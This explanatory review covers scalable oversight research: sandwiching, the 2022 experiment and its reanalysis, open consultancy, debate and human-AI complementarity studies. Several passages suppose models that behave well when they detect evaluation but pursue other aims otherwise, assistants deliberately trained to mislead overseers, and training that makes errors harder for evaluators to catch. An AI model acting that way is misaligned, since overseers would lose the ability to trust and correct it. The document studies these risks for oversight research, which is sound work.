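A group of specialists might together act as the experts even if none of them could alone. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider questions that span several fields. A cardiologist, for example, may not know what is wrong with a patient but may be confident that it isn't a heart condition. The paper shows how to estimate an AI system's accuracy from such rejections.

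Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the correct answer lies in that field. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the correct answer. If the specialist says no, they know that one answer is wrong and check whether the AI system chose it.

A system can avoid the rejected answer and still be wrong. With four options, the specialist rejects one of three wrong answers, so a system that answers wrongly escapes two times out of three. To correct for this, let q be the share of rejections that the system avoids. Its estimated accuracy is

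A = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

If there are four options and the system avoids the rejected answer 90% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

Rejections carry less information than correct answers, so the researchers need n × (1 + (K − 2)/A) rejections to match the precision of n correct answers, where K is the number of options per question and A is the system's accuracy. For a system that is right 70% of the time on four-option questions, matching 100 correct answers takes 386 rejections. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, it takes 7,100 rejections.

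Yin and colleagues tested the method on standard examinations, Japanese financial reports from 16 industries, and medical abstracts sorted by type of disease. On the medical abstracts, rejections alone gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, compared with 70.4% from correct answers. On the smaller set of financial reports, the estimate from rejections was so noisy that it was nearly useless. Combining rejections with correct answers usually gave more reliable estimates. The researchers also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems outperformed hand-designed ones.

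No specialists took part in these tests. The researchers generated the rejections from the known answers, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists would sometimes fail to recognise an unusual case in their own field. If they wrongly rejected 30% of such cases, independently of the system's mistakes, the estimate for a system that is right 70% of the time would fall to about 54%. Such errors seem likely, since difficult diagnoses are often difficult because the disease doesn't look the way a specialist expects.

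The method also estimates average accuracy rather than marking each answer. Researchers could ask all the specialists about each case and see which answer none of them rejects. But if each specialist is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all of them are right in only 81% of cases with four specialists and 44% with sixteen. The method doesn't work at all for illnesses that involve several fields, or for advice that isn't a choice between fixed options. Pooled rejections could therefore extend sandwiching to some questions that no single expert can answer, but they are a poor replacement for an expert who can assess a whole case.

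### From sandwiches to models beyond every expert

Sandwiching requires experts, but its purpose is to develop methods for when there are none. Cotra argued that a method that lets less capable people match more capable ones has a good chance of still working when the model becomes slightly better than the best experts. Her conditions were that the method must not depend on the experts' knowledge, and that similar tools should work in several fields and for people at several levels of ability.

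Researchers could look for a trend across such levels. If a method closes about 60% of the gap for school pupils, undergraduates and doctoral students, each overseeing work just beyond their ability, it may well close a similar share at the next level. If the figures are 70%, 55% and 40%, the method is probably becoming less effective as the level rises. A steady trend would be fairly good evidence of how the method would perform a small step beyond the experts, but much weaker evidence for a large step, since nobody could check the points in between.

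Wentworth expected the sandwiching problem itself to be hard to solve. He compared it to a business owner hiring a lawyer to write a contract, when only the owner knows what they want and only the lawyer knows the law. An owner who was also a contract expert would usually get a much better contract. People have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution, and product designers have the same trouble with engineers.

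The analogy is a good reason to doubt that people will succeed by talking things over with a model, but a weaker reason to doubt methods that no client could use on a lawyer. Participants in the first sandwiching experiment could erase the model's memory of the conversation and ask again to see whether its answers were consistent. Developers can also retrain a model or set copies of it against each other. Cotra accepted that solving the sandwiching problem might require new ideas, but thought that trying to solve it could help researchers find them.

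Hubinger worried that researchers who tried to produce good medical advice would mostly do engineering specific to medicine. He compared this with writing a Go program full of tricks specific to Go, which would teach little about AI in general. He would have preferred people to work on getting language models to answer honestly. Cotra replied that they might then spend their time on errors that anyone can spot, whereas sandwiching makes them work on cases where the model knows something its supervisors don't. Hubinger thought this was a good point but still expected a lot of useless product engineering. Requiring one method to work in several fields would reduce that risk.

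Yudkowsky saw some value in having people who are easy to fool supervise a model while people who are harder to fool check the result, though he said researchers shouldn't try too many times or use too capable a system. He mainly objected to assuming that success would carry over to a much more intelligent AI. He wanted researchers to list the conditions that held in their experiment but might not hold later. For instance, the model may have been too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or training may have put only light pressure on it to find answers that people approve of. Like Dai, he worried that a very capable system might change its supervisors' surroundings.

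Light pressure is a particular problem for experiments with a fixed model, because nothing has trained the model to get its mistakes past these evaluators. Suppose 80% of a model's possible answers to a question are right and the evaluator approves them, 18% are wrong and the evaluator rejects them, and 2% are wrong but convincing, so the evaluator approves them too. The evaluator's catch rate, the share of wrong answers they reject, is 90%. If the model is then trained with one point of reward for each approved answer, the idealised formula for RLHF at β = 3 predicts that the share of wrong answers falls from 20% to 3.5%, but the catch rate falls from 90% to 31%. The model is better overall, but the evaluator misses most of its remaining mistakes. A sandwiching experiment with the original model would have made the evaluator look far better at overseeing the trained model than they are.

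Bowman and colleagues point out that debate partly addresses this, because a debater assigned the wrong answer must argue for it as convincingly as it can. Participants then face capable, misleading arguments even from a model that is normally helpful. Researchers could also include training in the inner loop, as the original design allows, and have experts score the model after it has learned from the non-experts' judgements.

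None of this helps if the model can detect that it is being tested. Yudkowsky's version assumed a system that doesn't anticipate the people who will check its answers. One that does could answer well whenever experts might be looking and pursue other aims once they are gone. Cotra was very uncertain whether sandwiching would help with this, but hoped that researchers would first meet milder forms of the behaviour in models too weak to do much harm. Researchers can prepare by giving non-experts an assistant deliberately trained to mislead them, like the chess program that loses on purpose. The experts can then count how often the non-experts notice, but as with planted mistakes, the count covers only deceptions that someone thought to include.

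## The 2022 sandwiching experiment and its reanalysis

The first sandwiching experiment, which Bowman and colleagues published in November 2022, tested one of the simplest oversight methods. Non-experts chatted with an unreliable AI assistant and then answered difficult multiple-choice questions. They did better than the assistant, and much better than they did without it. But a later reanalysis suggests that on one of the two question sets, people could have got the same score by answering the questions they knew and copying the assistant on the rest.

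### Questions, participants and interface

One question set came from MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. One question asks for the legal name of a condition of sale that bars anyone from dividing farmland into plots of less than two acres. The researchers expected the model to know many of the relevant facts but to be bad at combining them, which would leave room for the person to contribute. The other set came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of long stories and articles. The five-minute limit kept participants from reading the whole text, but the model received all of it.

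Surge AI, a data-labelling company, recruited the participants. The results cover four people per set and exclude the two who had beaten the model unaided. Including them would have raised the average unaided score from 57% to about 63% on MMLU and from 49% to about 57% on QuALITY. Surge paid participants at least $20 an hour, with no bonus for correct answers, but the researchers thought everyone made a serious effort.

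Each participant answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without help. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chatbot that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful. Participants saw a chat window next to the question, but the software did not pass the question to the model, so they had to decide what to ask. A reset button cleared the model's memory but left the old messages on screen. Participants finished each question by choosing one of four answers and one of five confidence levels, from 25% (a pure guess) to 100%.

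For the reading task, the researchers told participants that copying the assistant would get them less than three quarters right, and said they hoped for 80 or 90%. They also suggested techniques such as asking the assistant for quotations or for the best arguments for and against each answer.

Bowman and colleagues showed participants the correct answer after each question to help them learn which ways of questioning the model worked. This also removed one of the hardest parts of oversight, which is deciding without an answer key whether a method is reliable enough to use. Participants don't seem to have learned much from the answers, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the assisted questions. Anything they did learn would also have helped with the unaided questions, which came later, making the model's help look less valuable.

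### How much of the gap the participants closed

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The votes gave more weight to participants who were more confident.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone, average | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| People alone, vote of four | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best result | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model, average | 75.4 | 76.8 |
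| People with the model, vote of four | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The model got its best result with 20 attempts at reasoning through each question. On MMLU, it also saw five sample questions with answers. Showing it these answers did not strictly follow the rule against expert input, but the participants also saw correct answers.

The participants closed 55% of the gap between unaided humans and experts on MMLU (18.2 of 32.8 points) and 63% on QuALITY (28.2 of 44.9). The model's best result is a more useful baseline for judging oversight, and the participants closed 40% of the gap between that result and the experts on MMLU (9.8 of 24.4) and 37% on QuALITY (9.9 of 26.6).

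The expert score for QuALITY is more solid than the one for MMLU. It comes from people who answered with no time limit, while the MMLU score is the benchmark creators' guess at how well a committee of specialists would do. The participants closed about half the gap between the model's best result and the expert score if such a committee would score 85%, and a third if it would score 95%.

The experiment was also small. All four participants in a group answered the same 100 assisted questions, so the margin of error on their average score is about 4 points if their mistakes were unrelated and about 8 if they all missed the same questions. Even with the larger margin, they scored slightly higher than the model, but on MMLU they could have closed anywhere from 6% to 75% of the gap.

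### How participants questioned the model

The participants did more than ask for an answer. Their conversations averaged 10.9 turns and two resets on MMLU. On QuALITY, where time was short, they averaged 6.3 turns and hardly any resets.

On MMLU, participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before mentioning the question itself, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. In the conversation about the farmland, the participant asked what each of the four possible terms meant and which one applied, then reset the model and gave it the whole question. Both times the model correctly chose "negative covenant".

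Another technique was to turn each option into a separate true-or-false question, with a reset after each. If the model calls two of the four options true, it must be wrong about at least one of them. Participants also found that the model readily accepted corrections. This helped when they had spotted a real mistake, but the model agreed just as readily with their misunderstandings.

On QuALITY, participants asked the model for quotations and then searched the text to check that they were real. A paraphrase could also be useful if it contained a distinctive term to search for, such as "radium gun". The model was less helpful with questions of interpretation, such as a story's message, and tended to invent things or read too much into weak hints when answering them.

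These techniques can expose an answer that is inconsistent or that the text does not support, but they are much less useful against a mistake that the model makes every time. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, the question was which leadership style got the most work out of participants in a 1939 experiment. The correct answer was authoritarian leadership. One participant in the sandwiching experiment asked the model about the 1939 study in general, then asked separately whether laissez-faire and authoritarian leadership had produced the most work, starting a fresh conversation each time. The model rejected both and kept favouring leaders who gave people a say. The participant followed the recommended procedure quite carefully but chose "democratic".

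### Confident mistakes

With the model's help, the participants' average confidence rose from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Their accuracy rose too, so on QuALITY their confidence ended up close to their score of 77%. On MMLU they went from slightly underconfident to overconfident. Bowman and colleagues also measured calibration error, which is the average difference between each confidence level and the share of correct answers at that level. This error fell from 17 to 7 points on QuALITY but doubled from 6 to 12 on MMLU.

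On MMLU, the vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 questions, and 81% of those answers were correct. About 16 of the vote's 22 wrong answers therefore had the highest confidence. On QuALITY, about 11 of the 14 wrong answers did. Sending only the answers with lower confidence to an expert would have missed most of the mistakes.

Part of this comes from the researchers combining the answers by multiplying the participants' probabilities, which treats the four people as independent sources. If each of them is 60% sure of the same answer and divides the rest equally between the other three answers, the combined probability of that answer is more than 99%. But all four had consulted the same model, so its mistakes could mislead all of them.

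Bowman and colleagues concluded that the method was not reliable enough for high-stakes use. They added that multiple-choice questions are common on the web, so the model had in effect been trained on this kind of task, whereas oversight matters most when a model does tasks unlike those in its training. The participants could also learn only what the model would say when asked. Other incentives, or tools for examining the model's internals, might have revealed more.

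### A rule that requires no checking

Bowman later gave the conversations to researchers who wanted to know why the teams had done so well. He also gave them data from a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, report that longer conversations were associated with more mistakes on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They were most accurate when they asked the model nothing, and less accurate when they had reset it at least once.

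The pattern was stronger in the repeat experiment. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of the paper, reports averages of 3.6 messages for right answers and 5.8 for wrong ones. On QuALITY, conversation length made no significant difference in either experiment.

Recchia and colleagues suggest that on MMLU, many participants may have answered questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they did not. This would explain why longer conversations went with more mistakes, since participants who knew the answer would not need to talk to the model and would usually be right. However, it does not show that participants used this strategy, because people who were carefully examining the model's claims would also have longer conversations about harder questions.

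A simple calculation shows how well the rule could have worked. Suppose that people either know an answer or guess among the four options, and let k be the share of questions they know. Their unaided MMLU score then gives

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.572

so k is about 0.43. Suppose also that the model is right equally often on the questions they know and the ones they don't. If they answer the 43% themselves and copy the model's direct answers on the rest, they score

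0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.756

or 75.6%. The participants actually scored 75.4%. On average, all their definitions, resets and cross-examination got them no further than this rule would have.

For QuALITY, the same calculation gives k of about 0.31 and a score of 72%, nearly five points below participants' 76.8%. This is some evidence that participants did more than defer to the model on this reading task, where they could check a quotation against the text. Recchia and colleagues likewise think the rule would have helped little on this task, because participants had no time to read the stories.

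The close match on MMLU is partly luck, since the result depends on the assumptions. Questions that are easy for people are probably easy for the model too. If the model was right on 75% of the questions people knew, it must have been right on only 44% of the others to average 57.2%. The rule would then score 68%, and the participants' 75.4% would look much more like successful oversight. But participants may also have got better answers from the model by the way they questioned it. If they could get its best results through conversation, the rule would score 80% on MMLU and 77% on QuALITY, and participants would have done no better than the rule on either set.

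The overall scores therefore do not establish whether the participants were good at checking the model. They do show that a person and a model with different knowledge can together outscore either one alone, even if the person lacks that skill.

That advantage disappears as the questions get harder for people. Under the rule, people catch the model's mistakes only on questions they could have answered anyway, so their catch rate equals k. The first row below uses the estimate for MMLU, and the others are made-up examples of harder questions and better models:

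| Questions people know | Model's accuracy | Score under the rule | Model's mistakes that people catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 57% | 76% | 43% |
| 20% | 75% | 80% | 20% |
| 5% | 90% | 90.5% | 5% |
| 0% | 95% | 95% | 0% |

The score rises as people oversee the model less, and in the last row they approve everything it produces, including all of its mistakes. Scalable oversight is meant for cases like this, where a method that had only copied the rule's success on MMLU would fail completely.

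### Open consultancy as a baseline

To test whether an oversight method does better than deference, researchers need a baseline in which the judge can defer to the model's own answer. Consultancy, the standard baseline in research on debate, does not allow this. In consultancy, one model argues for an answer while a less capable judge asks it questions, but the researchers assign the model the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%.

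In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it chooses. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always agrees scores 75%. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, describe the method that Bowman and colleagues tested as similar to open consultancy. Open consultancy resembles everyday use of AI more closely than consultancy in which the model is assigned an answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer to a consultancy judge, and reports that many errors in human consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

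Fabien Roger's original version of the method, proposed in *Open consultancy* (2024), is stricter. Developers reward the model according to how convincing the judge finds its choice and argument, then use the model's choice as the final answer. If the best argument for the truth is usually more convincing than the best argument for a falsehood, even a model disposed to mislead the judge gets the most reward by choosing the truth. Roger thought researchers should check that debate improves on this simpler method.

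One researcher pointed out in a reply that a judge can get 90% by deferring completely to a model that is right 90% of the time, "while not supervising it at all". Assigning the answers at random prevents the judge from scoring well just by deferring, which makes it easier to measure how much the judge learns. A second researcher doubted that truth has the advantage Roger's argument depends on. A capable model could write plausible proofs both that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one might accept it, whereas a debate would show the judge both.

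The two comparisons are useful for different purposes. Random assignment is better for testing whether judges can tell good arguments from bad ones. But a method that people would use in practice should at least beat open consultancy, because copying the model's answer takes no effort.

Kenton and colleagues tested open consultancy with AI models as judges. The judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or wrong answer. Training a model on such verdicts would reward wrong answers as much as right ones.

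### Talking to a model that knows more

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that participants were unlikely to know the answers to, which made it hard to benefit from answering some themselves and deferring to the model on the rest. In the first, 192 participants from the recruitment website Prolific each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban grammar. The model, GPT-3.5, had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly.

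Participants first gave their own answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, then answered again. They could not look anything up elsewhere. The researchers taught them the techniques from the 2022 experiment, including definitions, true-or-false questions and resets. Participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question.

They scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. This was significantly below the model's own 75%, which they could have matched by copying all its answers, and below the score of about 78% that the deference rule would have predicted.

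Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had answered wrong, and 72 of them got it right, a catch rate of 37.5%. But participants also ended up wrong or undecided on roughly 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly, which more than cancelled the benefit.

Some of the 72 successes had little to do with checking. In 20, the model gave the right answer this time, and in a few others the participant made an error in the form or learned nothing useful. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. So people can sometimes find mistakes by careful questioning, as the participants in 2022 believed. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model that deceives competently or makes the same mistake every time.

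Before starting the conversation, half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers. They were more accurate than the others, both overall (73% versus 69%) and when the model was wrong. However, the overall difference was not significant, and the researchers had not planned the analysis of the model's wrong answers in advance.

The researchers also offered some participants a £6 bonus if an AI system could learn from their technique, but this made no clear difference to their answers. When GPT-3.5 imitated each person's conversations on 72 new questions, its best score was 84.9%, up from its usual 75%. That score came from imitating a participant with unusually long conversations, which may have let the model reason for longer. It was also the highest of 192 attempts, so luck may have contributed.

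### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

The second experiment gave people access to the web and much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. Participants stated their confidence, read an answer by GPT-4 with its reasoning, and stated their confidence again. They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online before giving a final verdict. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly.

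Half of the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of a sentence about crying at a funeral. The two options differed in a single word, and GPT-4 suggested looking up the exact meaning of each. This is close to the use of an assistant in recursive reward modelling to help a person evaluate an output, although here the same model wrote both the answer and the advice.

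The advice did not help. Participants who received it averaged 73% and those who did not averaged 74%, both just below the 75% they would have got by copying the AI. The researchers designed the experiment to detect an improvement of about eight points, but scores varied so little between people that even a benefit of more than about two points looks unlikely, at least for these questions.

In the first of two waves of participants, those with the advice did significantly worse than those without it. The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and changed the instructions. They also asked specialists about the advice for the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong. The specialists thought that only 39% of the suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction, and only 55% of those that GPT-4 had marked as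 high priority.

Ten other people researched the same 48 questions without seeing any AI answers, and they too averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. An average from ten people is very uncertain, but it suggests how much the assisted participants may have missed. If people's own research and the AI made unrelated mistakes, at least one of them would be right on 93% of the questions, yet participants who had both did no better than the AI alone.

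A possible reason, based on the confidence ratings, is that participants were on average more confident in the AI's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Many participants treated finding no evidence against the AI's answer as evidence for it. One, unsure about a legal question, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

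This reasoning can be sound. Suppose someone is 75% confident in an answer, and their research turns up an apparent contradiction for 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. Their confidence should rise to 82% if they find none and fall to 43% if they find one. For wrong answers, their average confidence should therefore drop to about 66%, even though it would rise in most cases. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers went up, so they were probably giving too much weight to finding nothing, or disregarding contradictions they found.

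The AI's answers were wrong on only 12 of the questions, though, and most of the available information on some of these may have been misleading. Participants also became more confident when the AI was right than when it was wrong, so their research had some value.

Recchia and colleagues say that their null results apply only to the simple methods and questions they tested and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They did not test debates with several rounds, and experts might be less easily swayed than laypeople. Better research questions might also have helped. But they knew of no public experiment in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant.

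Recchia and colleagues also expect confirmation bias to affect methods that do not show evaluators the model's answer, because evaluators can often guess it. For example, someone judging whether a powerful model is aligned already knows it will claim to be, and may be inclined to believe it because it is so often right about other things. The researchers therefore suggest that some experiments deliberately show evaluators the model's answer first, then test whether an oversight method can still change their minds when that answer is wrong.

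## Whether assisted evaluators correct the AI or agree with it

A person who works with an AI system can become more accurate by noticing its mistakes or, if the system is usually right, by agreeing with it more often. Only noticing mistakes makes the person useful as an overseer. When researchers measured the two effects separately, most of the help they tried led people to agree more, and little of it led them to catch more mistakes.

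### Catching mistakes and overruling right answers

Researchers need both the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong answers on which the person is right, and the overruling rate, which is the share of the AI's right answers on which the person is wrong. On yes-or-no questions, someone who contradicted the AI every time would catch all its mistakes but also overrule all its right answers. Someone who copied every answer would score 0% on both measures.

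Suppose an AI system gets 70 out of 100 questions right, and people answer the same questions with and without its help:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| AI's right answers that people also get right | 49 of 70 | 63 of 70 |
| AI's wrong answers that people get right | 12 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| People's accuracy | 61% | 69% |
| Overruling rate | 30% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 40% | 20% |
| Score of a perfect selector | 82% | 76% |

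With the AI's assistance, people's accuracy rises by eight points, but the rate at which they catch its errors halves. They are still slightly less accurate than the AI alone, so anyone who wanted only the most accurate answers would use the AI without them.

The perfect selector in the last row is imaginary. It looks at the person's answer and the AI's answer, and picks the right one whenever there is one. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* calls the share of all questions on which only the person is right the "opportunity", and the share on which only the AI is right the "risk". The selector's score is

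P(AI right) + opportunity = P(person right) + risk

so it beats the better of the two by whichever is smaller, the opportunity or the risk. Without help, the opportunity in the example is 12 points and the risk is 21, so the selector beats the AI by 12 points. With help, it beats the AI by only six.

People and an AI can gain more from working together if they make different mistakes. If each is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, always choosing the correct answer when either has it would give 91% accuracy, compared with 70% if they make exactly the same mistakes. Researchers call it human-AI complementarity when a person and an AI together outperform either one alone.

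### Debate with human judges

Debate could raise the catch rate, because each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early results, which were mixed. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that short debates didn't help people answer questions about long stories. In 2023 Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser, when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that judges did better still when the debaters had been optimised to persuade. When the debaters have no hidden text, debate hasn't reliably beaten letting the judge answer alone.

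As Recchia and colleagues point out, the advisers in these comparisons were right only half the time. This makes debate look better by comparison, because a debate judge always hears an argument for the right answer, while half the judges with a consultant hear only an argument for the wrong one. An ordinary AI adviser that is right 90% of the time would mislead far fewer people.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 68 people judged claims about COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream beliefs about the disease and half held sceptical ones. In each session, a person judged a claim true or false, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% in the 448 sessions with debaters and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% in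 the 448 sessions with a consultant.

Debate had its clearest advantage among people with mainstream beliefs. The published figures imply that these people corrected about the same share of their wrong first answers after a debate (43%) as after talking to a consultant (42%). But they abandoned only 13% of their right answers after a debate, compared with 36% after talking to a consultant. Debate mainly helped by keeping people from being talked out of right answers, which is what a consultant defending a false claim tries to do. Among sceptics, debate's advantage was smaller and could have been due to chance.

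The results also allow a rough estimate of how people would do with a better adviser. They gave the right final answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the consultant is right a share p of the time, their expected accuracy is

0.84 × p + 0.37 × (1 − p)

People advised by a consultant would score 70%, the same as with debate, if the consultant were right about 70% of the time. With a consultant that is right 90% of the time, they would score 79%, compared with 90% if they just copied its answers. These estimates assume that a consultant would be equally persuasive if it chose its own side, and that people would still score 70% with debate. Neither assumption is certain, but debate's ten-point lead in the experiment clearly depends on how often the researchers made the consultant argue for a false answer.

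Carro and colleagues ran a similar comparison with stronger debaters and less familiar topics. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among people who questioned a consultant.

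The rise in the debate group was statistically significant, but good arguments may not explain all of it. Each question had two options, so people who start at 41% accuracy and change their minds at random will drift up towards 50%. The groups were also small, at roughly 90 and 80 people, so a nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Taking a majority vote among several people who had read the same debate gave better results, with accuracy rising from 43.1% to 62.5%. Letting people discuss a debate with each other afterwards did not improve the results.

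The researchers also tested five commercial AI models that were weaker than the debaters, and these answered between 85% and 93% of the questions correctly without any debate. The comparison disadvantages the human judges, since the researchers sought misinformed people and the models probably knew the topics from training. Still, anybody who copied the answers of one of these models would have done far better than the people who read a debate. Neither this experiment nor the one on COVID-19 included an adviser that could choose its own answer, so neither shows that debate works better than open consultancy.

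### Help that shows evidence without a verdict

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind varied the help participants received on the same task, which was to judge whether a sentence written by one of Google's Gemini models was factually accurate. An AI fact-checker split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict.

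Over 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, while a majority vote of people working alone was right 80.6% of the time. The fact-checker's confidence helped identify sentences on which people did better. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the people's vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the people's vote for those sentences and the AI's answers for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on.

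They then tested nine kinds of help on the sentences where the fact-checker was unsure. Each kind was given to a separate group of about 70 people, and a tenth group worked without help. On the 280 sentences, unassisted individuals were right 71.3% of the time when the fact-checker's verdict was right, and 61.5% of the time when it was wrong (their catch rate).

Showing people the fact-checker's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than people without help, so the two effects largely cancelled out. Showing just the search results and selected quotations was the only kind of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. It raised accuracy to 79.3% when the verdict was right, and people caught 64.0% of wrong verdicts, about the same as without help.

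A likely reason is that the fact-checker often found good sources but drew the wrong conclusion from them. Quotations let people use the sources without relying on its conclusion. The researchers couldn't confirm this because they sorted sentences by whether the final verdict was right and didn't check whether the evidence was sound.

One of the nine groups saw a short debate, consisting of two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts. The debate didn't help people when the AI was right or hurt them when it was wrong. Participants in this group had twice as much text to read as those in any other group and may have ignored it. The model also had not been trained to argue for both sides, so this was a weak test of debate.

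In a larger follow-up, a majority vote of people who saw only the evidence was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining their answers with the AI's raised this to 91.3%, which is better than the AI alone, the people alone, or the earlier combination without help. However, the follow-up was open to everyone who had taken part before, so many of the participants had practised.

People improved with practice. Unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set in a later round, up from 75.1% in the first. Combining their unassisted votes with the AI's answers gave 90.3%, so the evidence may have contributed closer to one point than two to the 91.3%. By then, showing people evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. An assistant that helps beginners may therefore need to be replaced within weeks.

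### Combining judgements on many kinds of task

Fact-checking suited this approach unusually well, because the AI tended to be unsure when it was wrong and people could look things up. Rishub Jain, one of the two lead researchers, then led two broader studies. In the first, published in May 2026, Xu and colleagues collected 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions tested expert knowledge and the ability to research online, read long texts, solve puzzles and detect deception. GPT-5 mini answered each question 20 times, and 420 people answered the questions without its help.

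The researchers left out one set of questions that the AI found too easy and tested ways of combining the AI's answers with people's on 952 of the remaining questions. The AI was right on 68.9% and a vote of the people on 49.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, which is about 29% of the questions the AI got wrong. Choosing the right answer whenever either the AI or the people had it would have scored around 78%.

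The best real rule for choosing between the two answers scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions out of 952. The researchers estimated that their study had only a 5.4% chance of detecting an effect this small, so the result is no evidence that combining the answers helped.

The study tested two kinds of help on the questions the AI was least confident about, and used 122 of them for the final comparison. In one version, people saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. The rise was 17.4 points on questions the AI got right but 5.3 points on those it got wrong, and the smaller rise could have been chance. People also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

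In the other version, the AI split each question into sub-tasks, almost nine on average. It gave people the ones it was unsure about, and then combined all the answers into one. The effect depended heavily on the kind of question:

| Questions | Number | People alone | AI alone | Sub-tasks shared between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 20 | 45% | 30% | 55% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
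| Puzzles | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Detecting deception | 17 | 53% | 82% | 0% |

Xu and colleagues report that people working with an AI outscored people working alone by 10 points on web research and 25 on long stories. In web research, people handled nearly half of the sub-tasks, and the joint answers beat both the people and the AI. On the stories, people handled only 0.5% of the sub-tasks, and the joint answers were exactly as accurate as the AI's own, so the 25-point gain came almost entirely from the AI. The numbers are also small. The joint answers got 11 web research questions right, compared with nine for people alone.

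The score of zero on deception is strange because guessing would have got eight or nine of the 17 questions right. Each was a yes-or-no question about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, and people who misjudged the conversations would be unlikely to get every one wrong. The combined answers probably didn't address the question, because none of the AI's sub-tasks had covered it.

### A larger test on safety tasks

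The later study, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, appeared in October 2026 and is the largest of the three. It covers 3,957 questions from eight sources, most of them closer to overseeing AI. Participants judged, for example, whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and whether an AI agent had secretly pursued a harmful goal. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people. Each question received three judgements under each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

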